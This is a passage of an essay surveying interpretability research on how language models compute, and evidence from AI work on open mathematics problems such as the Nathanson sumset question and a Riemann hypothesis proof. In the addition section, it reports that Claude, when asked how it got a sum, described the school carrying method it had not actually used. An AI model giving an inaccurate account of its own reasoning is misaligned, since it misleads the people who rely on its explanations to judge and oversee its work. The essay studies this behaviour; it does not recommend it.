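Models can also mention the right answer and then choose another. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) tested models on decisions about cancer treatment. In 3.1 to 9.1 per cent of cases, depending on the model, the model mentioned the correct next step in its written reasoning but made a different final decision. Some of these models may have considered the correct step and rejected it, so mentioning it does not prove that they knew it was correct.

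In other cases, a model can state the correct method but carries it out badly. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a "knowing-doing gap", in which a model writes a correct algorithm and then loses track of the values as it works through the steps. Having a computer run the algorithm avoids the problem. Even when a model had written a correct program for a public ARC puzzle, it misclassified 7 per cent of the pairs. Beger and colleagues' counts imply that running the program on those pairs would have cut the error rate to about 1 per cent.

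## What has been found inside the models

Researchers who study a neural network can look inside it, while a teacher who doubts that a student understands pendulums can only ask more questions. Everything the network does is arithmetic, so researchers can record every number while it works, change some of the numbers and run it again. Networks can give the same answer to a pendulum problem by doing different calculations: one has stored the answer 2.01 seconds, another applies 2π√(l/g) to anything on a string, and a third adds up torques.

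A network is a stack of layers, each of which uses weights adjusted during training to turn one list of numbers into another. The numbers have no labels, so the hard part is working out what they mean. Researchers look for circuits, which are groups of connected parts that carry out an identifiable computation. Their most complete results come from small networks that learned tasks whose rule the researchers already knew.

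### A network that adds with angles

Modular addition is clock arithmetic. Five hours after ten o'clock is three o'clock, because the count starts again after twelve. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add this way on a "clock" numbered from 0 to 112. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums and kept the rest for testing.

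The network soon got every training sum right but did badly on sums it had not seen, so it had memorised its exercises. After about 10,000 passes through the training sums, its accuracy on the unseen ones rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) reports that a researcher discovered it after forgetting to stop a training run before going on holiday.

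Nanda and colleagues then worked out the network's method, which treats every number as an angle. On a clock with P numbers, the number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P and k sets how many times the numbers go round the circle. The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, and combines two angles with identities from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

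sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

It then gives every possible answer c the score

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc).

The score is highest when c is the right answer. The count wraps around without any extra step because angles repeat after a full circle.

Take 5 + 4 on a clock with seven numbers, from 0 to 6, and let k be 1. Each number is then 51.4 degrees further round than the last, so 5 is at 257.1 degrees and 4 is at 205.7. Their cosines are −0.223 and −0.901, and their sines are −0.975 and −0.434. The identities give about −0.22 for the cosine of the combined angle and 0.97 for its sine. The scores are:

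| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The winner is 2, which is correct, because 9 is 2 more than 7.

One circle is not enough to separate 113 numbers reliably. If k is 1, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours score 0.998, so a tiny error could change the result. A larger k separates neighbours but gives some more distant numbers high scores. When k is 42, the neighbours score −0.69, but a number 35 places away scores 0.998. The network therefore used five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and added the scores. When k is 14, the number 35 places away scores only −0.52. If all five scores count equally, the right answer totals 5 and that number totals about 1.5.

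A formula can fit a network's numbers by coincidence, so Nanda and colleagues tested theirs by removing parts of the network's computation. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output made the network's errors clearly larger, while keeping only those five reduced its measured error by 70 per cent. When they blocked the parts of the signal that carry the five frequencies to the output, the network did worse than guessing. These tests show that the network relies on this method, which correct answers alone could not have shown.

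Once the researchers knew the method, they could also watch it develop. For the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised answers. From then until pass 9,400, the circuit that carries out the method grew and gradually took over the training sums, while performance on unseen sums hardly changed. That performance jumped between passes 9,400 and 14,000, as the network shed its memorised answers. Training penalised large weights, and the circuit needs less weight than a store of answers does. Networks trained without such a penalty did not make this jump. An examiner who tested the network at pass 9,000 would have concluded that it had only memorised, although most of the general method was already in place.

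At first, researchers found nothing so neat in networks that learned to multiply on a clock. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that they had been using the wrong mathematical tool to look, and that the networks turn multiplication into addition. On a clock with seven numbers, for example, the first six powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, and then they repeat. To multiply 4 by 5, one can add their positions in this list, 4 and 5. That makes 9, which is the same as position 3 because the list repeats every six numbers, so the answer is 6. A failure to find a theory inside a network may therefore mean only that researchers looked for it in the wrong form.

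*A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) describes a quite different kind of network, an image-generating model, that groks addition and uses the same trigonometric identities. Networks can also learn other methods. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites earlier work in which networks learned different circuits for the same sums when researchers changed the training settings.

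These experiments show that a network that starts by memorising can go on to find a compact, correct method from examples alone. However, the task involves only one operation on 113 numbers, which is far less than a theory such as mechanics covers.

### Accurate orbits without Newton's law

Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Newton later derived the ellipses from a law of force that also applies to other kinds of motion. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns Newton's law.

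A transformer with 109 million weights learned to predict the next position in a simulated solar system from the earlier ones. Its training data covered 10 million solar systems with 1,000 positions each, and two coordinates per position made 20 billion tokens. On new solar systems, its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for and 1 is perfect.

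That figure is less impressive than it looks, because planets move only a little between observations. Repeating the planet's last position would already give an R² of about 0.998, measured against always guessing the average position on the orbit. The network's errors show more clearly that it could predict orbits. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from repeating the last position, and a hundred steps ahead it was still about 1,000 times smaller.

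To find out what else a network trained to predict orbits had learned, Vafa and colleagues gave it a few examples of a new task and looked at how it continued. Most people continue 2, 4, 6 with 8, which reveals something about how they think of numbers. Researchers call such a tendency an inductive bias. In Newtonian mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities at one moment, together called the state, determine everything that happens next. If the network's inductive bias matches Newtonian mechanics, it should treat two situations alike whenever their states are alike, even in a new task.

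Vafa and colleagues made 100 small datasets, each with outputs that were a simple function of the state. They trained a separate copy of the network on each and compared the copies' predictions for other orbits. The copies often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar states.

They also trained the network to give the force on each planet. Newton's law is

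F = Gm₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. For our own solar system, they supplied 1 per cent of the true forces, and the network's predictions for the rest were poor. In a larger test with 10,000 solar systems, they had a program search for the formula that best fitted the network's predictions. They did this for five samples and got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance at all. A simple comparison program that received the true state, and copied the forces from the two most similar cases, led the search to Newton's law all five times.

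Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it constructs a different law for each sample. The formulas alone are weak evidence for this, because the program derived all five from one trained network's predictions, using a different sample of 1,000 each time. When predictions follow no simple law, a search for one will tend to fit chance patterns in the sample. A safer conclusion is that the predictions did not follow Newton's law or any other simple law that the search could find.

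The force on a planet can't be calculated from its orbit alone, because the force depends on the planet's mass, and a light planet and a heavy one can follow the same orbit. The mass cancels, just as a pendulum bob's does. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this, but the results were still poor. In the larger test, they gave the network two true forces from every orbit, which determined the unknown masses and left only the distance to account for. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, both of which move noticeably.

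A test with the board game Othello suggests why a network can predict so well without having learned the law. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict moves, and nearly all the predicted moves were legal. When they had a network reconstruct the board, it often got some pieces wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board were frequently the same as on the right one, so the network had kept enough information to predict legal moves. Similarly, a network can predict an orbit from its ellipse without representing the force that produces it.

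### Changing how the network learns

Some of the failure came from the way the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave every bin its own token. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, point out that such a network starts with no information about which bins are next to each other, so it has to learn how the bins are arranged as well as how objects move. They could recover the coordinates from the original network's internal codes with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clumps. A network can hardly calculate 1/r² without accurate positions.

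Liu and colleagues made three changes. They gave the network ordinary decimal coordinates instead of bins, and added small random errors to the positions during training so that it would learn to recover from its own mistakes. They also varied how many past positions it could see. Two are enough in Newtonian mechanics, because together they show where the planet is and how fast it is moving. For a short time step Δt,

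next position ≈ 2 × (current position) − (previous position) + (acceleration) × Δt².

When the network was given only two positions at a time, the researchers could read the force from its internal numbers almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.999. When it was given 100, the R² for the force fell to about 0.9, but they could read the size and shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998. They call the first network Newtonian and the second Keplerian. The Keplerian network predicted positions far ahead better, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to small errors.

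This result shows that the same kind of network can encode either theory's quantities, and that better predictions need not come from the deeper theory. It is weaker evidence that the network discovered Newton's law. Restricting the network to two positions gives it part of Newton's theory, because the equation above then leaves only the acceleration to work out. All the planets also orbited the same sun, so the force depended only on position, whereas the suns in the original experiment had different masses. Being able to read a quantity from a network doesn't prove that the network uses it. Liu and colleagues also did not repeat the test in which a network has to learn forces from a few examples.

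Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) ran a test of that kind in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*. They kept the bins but recorded each planet's position relative to its star, and added a training task in which the network predicts how its own internal state will change as the planet moves. Each network then learned from 25 true forces per orbit, and the researchers tested it on 424 others. They scored direction by the cosine of the angle between the predicted and true forces, which is 1 when the two point the same way. The average rose from 0.337 for the ordinary network to 0.544 for the changed one. Those averages correspond to angles of roughly 70 and 57 degrees, so the predicted forces were still far from pointing reliably at the star. The comparison also rests on a single training run of each network.

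The models' forecasts can become more accurate while obeying physics less closely. Building the geometry of relative motion into the network cut the average squared error in position from 0.203 to 0.063. A real orbit keeps its angular momentum constant, which is why a planet speeds up as it nears its star, but angular momentum drifted more in the more accurate forecasts, by 0.61 on the researchers' scale compared with 0.45.

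The original result therefore holds for one way of training a network, but neither reply overturns its main lesson, that accurate prediction doesn't guarantee a network has learned the underlying law. The result is weak evidence about language models, which have read Newton's law many times. Vafa and colleagues tested three, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on five solar systems. They gave each model a planet's positions and ten force values, and asked for the missing values. Most of the answers were poor. But they didn't tell the models that the values were forces, so even a model that knew Newton's law perfectly would first have had to guess that it applied.

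### Features that researchers can turn up and down

A language model's internal state at each layer is a list of thousands of numbers. Most of these numbers respond to a mix of unrelated things, although researchers had hoped that each would stand for a single concept. According to the leading theory, which Beckmann and Queloz explain, this is because a model has more concepts to represent than numbers, so it represents each concept as a direction, a particular pattern across many numbers, and the patterns overlap. Researchers call these directions features.

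To separate them, researchers train a second network to rewrite the model's state as a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero. The nonzero entries often correspond to something recognisable. In 2024, Adly Templeton and colleagues used this method on Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet and found millions of features. One responded to names and descriptions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in English and other languages, and to pictures of it. Beckmann and Queloz acknowledge that the method has faults, such as splitting one feature into several or picking up statistical accidents.

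A feature might also respond to the bridge without affecting what the model writes. So Templeton and colleagues forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum. When they asked Claude about its physical form, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, which is good evidence that the model uses the feature.

Researchers can use the same kind of intervention to distinguish between two ways of reaching an answer. Queloz and Beckmann describe an experiment in which Jack Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the case of a woman who is 30 weeks pregnant and has pain under her right ribs, a headache, nausea, high blood pressure and slightly raised liver enzymes. The model had to name one other symptom to ask about, and chose disturbed vision. This was sensible because the case suggests pre-eclampsia, a dangerous condition of pregnancy that can affect sight. But a model could also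 reach this answer by association, because medical texts often mention all these symptoms together.

Lindsey and colleagues traced which features activated which others. The features for the woman's symptoms activated one for pre-eclampsia, which activated features for its other symptoms. When they suppressed the pre-eclampsia feature, the model instead suggested asking about loss of appetite, which fits the alternative diagnosis of a bile duct disorder. The model had therefore reached its first answer largely through the pre-eclampsia feature. This result comes close to distinguishing structural grasp from surface matching, which an exam could not have done. But it covers only one question, and the tracing method is approximate and leaves part of the computation unexplained.

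### How a language model adds

Addition is the best-studied case of a language model using a general method, and the findings are mixed. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses at least two routes at once. One produces a rough estimate of the total, near 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the total ends in 5. Together they give the correct answer, 95, which is the number ending in 5 closest to 92.

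When someone asks the model how it got 95, it describes the method taught in school, which is to add the ones, carry the 1 and add the tens. That method is correct, but Lindsey and colleagues found that the model had not used it. A model's explanation is therefore poor evidence of how it reached an answer.

The model's method can give correct answers even though its parts are crude. The last digit of a sum depends only on the last digits of the numbers, and a rough estimate is enough to settle the other digits if it is off by less than five. If the estimate were worse than that, the method would produce answers that are wrong by exactly ten.

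Other models combine many more rules of this sort. As Queloz and Beckmann report, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3 does arithmetic with a collection of heuristics that each work only for a limited range of numbers. Such a collection can cover the sums in a test without covering all others.

But Sheridan Feucht and colleagues (2026) found a much more general circuit in Llama 3.1, a closely related model. It consists of just 28 neurons (the network's basic units) and handles ordinary sums as well as questions about months, weekdays and hours. To find the month eight months after June, the model turns June into 6, adds 8 to get 14, and later converts 14 into February. The circuit represents numbers as positions on several circles, much as Nanda and colleagues' small network did. For example, 4, 9, 14 and 19 share a position on a circle that repeats every 5, but have different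 positions on one that repeats every 20.

The model used the same decimal adder for everything, including months, which the researchers had expected it to count on a circle of twelve, with January following December. This is a small example of what Friedman and Kitcher call unification, because one method replaces several.

### Concepts, facts and principles

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to divide understanding in language models into three tiers. They start from the idea, common among philosophers, that understanding means grasping connections.

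The lowest of the three tiers of understanding is conceptual. A model has it when a feature connects the many ways in which one thing can appear, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. The second is understanding the state of the world, which means connecting features to represent facts, such as Michael Jordan's connection to basketball. The highest is principled understanding, which a model has when it no longer relies on separate facts because it has found a compact circuit that connects them. The clearest example given is modular addition, where the network replaced its list of sums with a single procedure.

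A first-tier model would recognise a hanging sign as a pendulum even if nobody used the word. A second-tier model would store the fact that a one-metre pendulum has a period of about two seconds. A third-tier model would have something like the torque argument, which gives the periods of the bob, the rod and the disc. A model can answer many textbook exercises using the second tier. Whether it understands the theory depends mainly on the third, where the well-documented circuits do arithmetic rather than mechanics.

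The tiers also help show what an intervention has established. Turning up the bridge feature is evidence of a concept, and suppressing the pre-eclampsia feature is evidence that the model connects a disease with its symptoms. Neither experiment shows that the model has a principle from which the symptoms follow. Beckmann and Queloz stress that a model that reaches a higher tier on some task still uses memorised fragments and rough rules from the lower tiers alongside its better methods.

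### Many mechanisms at once

Queloz and Beckmann (2026) centre their account on this coexistence, which they call polyphony, after music with several independent voices. A language model answers through many parallel mechanisms, some reliable and some not, which can help, duplicate or interfere with each other. It is usually safe to assume that a person who explains a method well can also use it and spot mistakes in it. Queloz and Beckmann argue that this assumption often fails for language models because separate mechanisms may support the different abilities.

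A model can give right answers for bad reasons. Researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to tell favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones, and it did this reliably. When they looked inside the model, they found it was relying partly on actors' names, because some actors had appeared mostly in well-reviewed films. When they swapped an actor's name for one that usually appeared in reviews with the opposite verdict, the model's verdict often changed.

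A model can also fail at a task despite containing mechanisms that do it correctly. Some models failed almost completely at matching brackets because less reliable mechanisms outweighed the correct ones. When researchers strengthened the reliable mechanisms, accuracy rose from about zero to nearly 100 per cent.

A more disputed case is a network that Vafa and colleagues trained in 2024 to predict each turn of taxi journeys in Manhattan. Nearly all its turns were legal, but some implied streets that could not exist, and it did much worse when forced to take detours. They concluded that it was very far from having the true map. Beckmann, Queloz and André Freitas later reported finding an accurate map inside it. They think it goes wrong because it represents its own position on the map too weakly, which matters most on long or unusual journeys. If they are right, the network had learned the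 streets but could not always use that knowledge.

The same possibility applies to potemkins. Mancoridis and colleagues asked GPT-4o to explain the ABAB rhyme scheme, in which alternate lines rhyme, and it did so correctly. When asked to complete a poem in that scheme, it paired "out" with "soft", although it correctly answered no when asked whether those words rhyme. Queloz and Beckmann argue that the model had the relevant knowledge, but that the knowledge did not control what it wrote. We cannot tell from the answers alone whether a suitable mechanism for writing the poem was missing, inactive, misapplied or outweighed.

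Extra thinking time seems to help partly by bringing existing mechanisms into use. Constantin Venhoff and colleagues (2026) compared a reasoning model with the base model it was built from. The reasoning model's written working consisted of a few kinds of move, such as planning, checking and going back, and the base model already had the patterns of activity behind these moves. The researchers then added a simple program that chose the next move and nudged the base model towards it, which closed most of the performance gap between the two models. For these models, reasoning training seems mainly to have taught when to use existing abilities.

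Queloz and Beckmann define a model as understanding what it is doing in a given case if sound circuitry produces the answer. That circuitry must be present, active, correctly applied and in control of the output. It can differ from case to case, and it can consist of parts that are unreliable alone, as when a model adds 36 and 59.

Their argument is strongest against conclusions drawn from a single answer. It is much weaker against a score on a large random sample, which still predicts results on similar problems. Like Millière and Rathkopf's account of bias, it could also be used to excuse every failure. The bracket experiment avoids this problem because the researchers found the mechanism, strengthened it and saw the failures disappear. Without such an experiment, the suggestion that a model understands something it gets wrong is only a guess.

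### Fractured understanding

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (Freeborn, 2026) starts from similar observations but reaches a less favourable verdict. On Freeborn's account, a system understands a property of a thing if it has an internal model that tracks real regularities, stable rules connect that model to the thing, and the system can predict the property reliably as a result. Understanding comes in degrees, from none in a system that only memorises to a lot in one whose compact model works across a wide range of conditions.

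Freeborn thinks neural networks often meet this standard but have what he calls fractured understanding, which falls short of scientific understanding in three ways. Their internal quantities tend not to match natural ones such as force and mass. They do not explicitly derive complicated things from simpler ones. They also unify phenomena only weakly, because they rely on many pieces that each work locally instead of a few principles that work everywhere.

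In one demonstration of this, he trained a small network on the heights of a curved surface with a central peak, a crater and some ripples, generated by a short formula made of cosines and exponentials. The network had 697 adjustable numbers and learned from 262,144 points, so it could not have stored them all. It copied the surface well, but built it from many small flat pieces joined at the edges. It had compressed the data, though not into anything like the formula. Vafa and colleagues' orbit network similarly predicted the planets' motion accurately without using Newton's quantities.

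Queloz and Beckmann reject the word "fractured" because it suggests that something whole has broken. They see parallel mechanisms as a different form of organisation, which can make a system more accurate and robust. In GPT-2, for example, when researchers switch off one part that helps identify which person a sentence refers to, other parts take over.

The two accounts differ partly in their subject. Freeborn deliberately leaves language models aside, because one would first have to ask whether they understand language and then whether that gives them an understanding of the world. The accounts also set different standards. Queloz and Beckmann want to know when to trust an answer, and for that a set of partial methods that reliably agree on the right result is enough. Freeborn compares networks with the ideal of a scientific theory, in which a few principles cover many cases, as Huygens's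 principle covers both pendulums and leaking tanks. A model with one reliable method for pendulums and another for tanks could meet Queloz and Beckmann's standard and still have only a fractured understanding of mechanics. Freeborn's standard is better for judging whether a system has grasped a theory.

### From one circuit to a whole model

The most complete account of a network's method is still the one for a single-layer transformer that does modular addition. Nanda and colleagues warn that the analysis took a lot of manual work and that their measures apply only to small networks on one task. In larger models, researchers have mostly traced short answers to simple questions. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens to solve a mechanics exercise, so explaining how it produced one token would leave most of the solution unexplained.

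Queloz and Beckmann reply that a full account isn't always necessary, because studying how a model does one type of task may be enough to decide whether to trust it on that task. They also treat the small networks as proof of what is possible, since a larger transformer should be able to learn whatever a small one can. Larger models have more room to memorise, but Queloz and Beckmann cite research suggesting that these models, if anything, generalise better. This makes it plausible that a leading model has general circuits for mechanics, but doesn't show that any particular model has them.

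A circuit that researchers have found and tested may not be the one a model uses in the next case. Researchers studying GPT-2 searched twenty times for a small set of connections that could do a task alone, each time discouraging the search from reusing earlier ones. They found several sets that worked and had little in common. If a known circuit is inactive, the model may therefore be using another sound circuit or a shortcut.

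A model can also answer wrongly when a circuit inside it is working correctly. Researchers found a circuit that detects whether an argument is valid from its form alone. The model tends to accept the valid argument "All apples are edible fruits; all edible fruits are fruits; therefore all apples are fruits." It is less likely to accept an equally valid argument whose premises are that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions. The circuit identifies both arguments as valid, but other mechanisms respond to how implausible the premises are and can outweigh it.

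## What solving open research problems shows

Nobody can yet trace a long solution through a leading model step by step. Another way to test whether models do more than recall is to give them open research problems. Nobody has solved these, so a model that solves one can't have memorised the solution. This rules out contamination, the main doubt about textbook scores.

Some problems listed as open already have answers, though. The mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of questions, and models have solved many of them. Gowers (2026), a mathematician who won the Fields Medal, recalls in *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro* that many of the early "solutions" were already in the literature or followed easily from known results. Scientific American reports that models can find preprints that even experts had not heard of.

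Even if a solution is new, it doesn't settle whether the model understands the theory. The model may have adapted a method from a similar problem, tried thousands of ideas until one worked, or relied on a mathematician for the important steps. People who argue about these results also tend to confuse whether the model understands the theory it used with whether people understand the proof or whether the proof leads to a new theory.

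### Problems with hidden answers, and problems with none

FrontierMath is a mathematics benchmark run by the research organisation Epoch AI. Its hardest part, Tier 4, contains research-level problems whose authors know the answers but have mostly not published them. In July 2025 the best model solved about 5 per cent of these problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on its release in September 2026, according to the Chinese news report *刚刚，GPT-6 Astra降世！AGI测试干到几乎满分* (李, 2026). Later that month it solved the last problem that no model had solved, henry (2026) reported in *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4*.

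The model is very unlikely to have recalled most of these answers. But Tier 4 scores only the final answer, so a correct answer could rest on an unsound argument, as some correct answers on QFT-Bench did.

*Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (Burnham) describes a later test from Epoch AI. It consists of 68 of Erdős's problems that were still open in August 2026, so there were no answers to keep secret. A system has to prove or disprove each one within a fixed budget, and a computer checks the proof. Because Epoch AI chose the problems in advance, readers will be able to see the failures as well as the successes.

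Most reports of solved problems leave out the attempts that failed. In *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, 2026), the mathematician Terence Tao said that models were having "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures". In one early trial that did count the failures, a group of mathematicians took ten lemmas, the smaller results that lead up to a theorem, from their own unreleased papers and gave AI companies a week to prove them. OpenAI's model seems to have proved five and Google's six, although experts disagreed about one of Google's. Those models are now well behind the best.

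### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. If you add up log p for every power of a prime p up to X, the total is close to X. The hypothesis is equivalent to saying that the total never differs from X by more than a fixed multiple of √X(log X)².

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof also covers the generalised hypothesis for a family of related functions. He released it only in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

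Alpöge describes who did what. The proof descends from a method that Sergei Stepanov used on a simpler counterpart of the hypothesis. To limit the number of solutions to an equation, one builds a polynomial that is zero at every solution, and arranges for each of these zeros to count M times. A polynomial of degree D has at most D zeros counted in this way, so

number of solutions ≤ D/M.

If the degree is 1,000 and each zero counts ten times, there are at most 100 solutions. The number of times a zero counts, M, is called its multiplicity, and mathematicians usually establish it by differentiating the polynomial. Whole numbers can't be differentiated this way, so mathematicians had no obvious way to get multiplicity when counting primes.

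After combining two ideas in a simplified setting, Alpöge guided the work to the corresponding situation for the primes. He and Claude considered imitating multiplicity with a chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, which means a thousand lifts for primes up to X = 1,000,000. Alpöge expects this suggestion to astonish other mathematicians, and he says Claude made tens of comparable ones.

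He also admits he has little mastery of some of the mathematics behind the later part of the proof. Claude must therefore have supplied a good deal of the argument that he could not have supplied himself, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it only filled in details. But the proof is poor evidence of what Claude could do alone. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta report that contrasts Alpöge's months of expert guidance with 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

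The original proof runs to about 17 million lines in 175,187 files. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Rubinstein (2026), a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, reports that the proof passed all four of his computer checks. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau, Claude, and colleagues at Anthropic posted a version of about 76,000 lines, which also passed.

### One idea, explained by the person it surprised

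The Riemann proof is still too new and too long for anyone to judge most of its ideas one by one. Gowers's trial of ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in the spring of 2026 was much smaller, and an expert has explained what the model contributed.

Gowers took his problems from a paper by the number theorist Mel Nathanson. If you add every pair in a set of k different whole numbers, including each number to itself, you get between 2k − 1 and k(k + 1)/2 different sums. For example, 0, 1 and 2 give five sums, while 0, 1 and 3 give six. Every count in that range is possible. Nathanson had shown that numbers no larger than 2ᵏ − 1 are enough to produce every count, and asked whether smaller numbers would be enough. In 17 minutes, the model proved that numbers up to a fixed multiple of k² are enough, which is the best possible result apart from the size of the multiple.

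Both arguments build their sets from a run of evenly spaced numbers, whose sums often coincide, and a Sidon set, in which every pair has a different sum. Once Gowers had untangled Nathanson's proof, it seemed to use the powers of two as its Sidon set. The model simply used a more compact Sidon set of a well-known kind. The first ten powers of two go up to 512, but a Sidon set of ten numbers can fit between 0 and 55.

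Gowers thinks the improvement is obvious only to someone who has first seen how Nathanson's proof really works, which would count as a grasp of its structure. He found it "very hard to say" whether the model had found the improvement this way.

He then asked about sums of h numbers, where h is greater than two. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had already worked out which totals are possible when k is large, but his sets needed numbers that grew exponentially with k. The model first made a moderate improvement, which Rajagopal considers a routine change to his work.

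What it did next impressed him. Rajagopal's sets include ones like 0, 1, 4, 16, 64, where each number after the 1 is four times the one before. If you add three numbers from this set, two different choices never give the same sum. If you add four, some do:

1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 + 0 + 0 + 0

4 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 16 + 0 + 0 + 0

and so on up the chain. The proof needs a controlled supply of such coincidences. But the chain makes the numbers enormous, and Rajagopal had no idea whether smaller numbers could behave similarly. He put that question to the model through Gowers.

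The coincidences come from pairs, x and 4x, and the model's construction keeps the pairs while dropping the chain. It starts with numbers u₁, u₂, …, uᵣ whose sums never coincide, even when many of them are added together. It then forms the set

{0, u₁, u₂, …, uᵣ, 4u₁, 4u₂, …, 4uᵣ}.

Each u gives one coincidence among the sums of four numbers, u + u + u + u = 4u + 0 + 0 + 0, and there are no others. A set of 21 numbers built like this has 10 coincidences and Rajagopal's chain of 21 has 19, but in both cases the number of coincidences grows in proportion to the size of the set. Mathematicians have known since 1938 how to find suitable starting numbers that grow only like a power of r. The rest of the model's proof closely follows Rajagopal's, with the new sets in place of the old.

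Rajagopal calls the idea "original and clever" and says he would have been proud to find it after a week or two of thought. The model took less than an hour to find it and prove that it worked. Gowers compares the whole result to a perfectly reasonable chapter of a doctoral thesis, one that "leant very heavily on Isaac's ideas".

This is some of the best evidence of understanding structure in the research results. A solver that copied only the surface form of Rajagopal's proof would have kept the geometric series. To replace the series, a solver has to distinguish the property that makes the proof work from the proof's incidental features, which the undergraduates in Chi and colleagues' experiments found hard.

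This evidence has limits. Rajagopal had already picked out which sets to replace and which properties mattered, so the model did not have to find the weak point in the proof. He says the idea is original as far as he can tell, but nobody can search everything the model has read. The new bound may also be far from the true value. For sums of five numbers, it grows like k¹²⁵⁰, while the best known lower bound grows like k⁵.

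### Why so many counterexamples?

In August 2026, a few days after OpenAI announced solutions to ten major problems, Gowers looked for a pattern in what models could solve. He observed in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) that nearly all the most famous results were examples or counterexamples. A counterexample is a single object that disproves a general claim.

Alpöge, using Claude, disproved the Jacobian conjecture, which Cook (2026) explains in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*. The conjecture is about functions made of polynomials, with as many outputs as inputs. The Jacobian determinant of such a function measures how much it stretches or shrinks space near each point. If the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, the function can be undone near any point, and the conjecture said that another polynomial function would then undo it everywhere. The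 counterexample is a function with three inputs.

Cook denies that Claude solved anything and compares it to chalk in a mathematician's hand. The comparison is poor because chalk does not suggest what to write. His claim that Claude did not know it had solved the conjecture is more plausible, but a system can use a theory well without knowing that its result is famous.

Another result concerns how many points there can be if every two are joined by a line in one of k colours and no triangle has all its sides the same colour. Splitting the points in half again and again, with a new colour for each split, allows 2ᵏ points. Two colours are enough for five points, and repeating that pattern allows more, 5^(k/2) or about 2.24ᵏ. OpenAI's model proved that the maximum grows faster than any fixed number raised to the power k. Gowers had once worked on the problem and had not necessarily expected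 to see it solved in his lifetime.

He doubts that models have a special talent for counterexamples. Nearly all mathematics involves looking for something that exists, even when the goal is to prove a general statement. He thinks models find counterexamples because they know a great deal of mathematics and can make a huge number of attempts. Both help with some ways of finding examples, such as running through the standard ones, picking one at random, or building one piece by piece.

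They help less when the solver has to judge whether an approach is making progress. Gowers calls this judgement a "nose", and in August he thought that models were worse at it than people. When he discussed open problems with GPT-5.6 Pro, it would often report that it had reduced his question to a narrower one. These reports sounded promising at first, but less so after five of them had led to no progress. Published proofs leave out the dead ends, so the training data contain little about when to give up.

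Recognizing which steps are promising can greatly shorten the search for a proof. Suppose a proof takes 20 steps, and at each step there are ten reasonable things to try, only one of which leads to the goal. There are then 10²⁰ paths, and a computer that tried a million of them every second would need about three million years. If the solver can rule out eight of the ten options at every step, about a million paths are left, and the same computer finishes in about a second. The proof checker Lean does not remove the problem, because it can confirm that a step is valid but not that it leads toward the goal.

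So raw search cannot explain how a model finds a long proof. The model must be discarding nearly all the bad directions, unless a person is doing that for it.

### What the later proofs change

The results on fluids fit Gowers's pattern, because a flow that "blows up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time, is an example. One of the best-known problems in mathematics was whether a smooth flow could blow up under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. In September Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with significant help from AI, proved blow-up for several related equations in which an outside force acts on the fluid. Tao (2026) described their work as extending Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa's approach of repeatedly adding small, rapid ripples to a flow and letting the slower motion amplify them.

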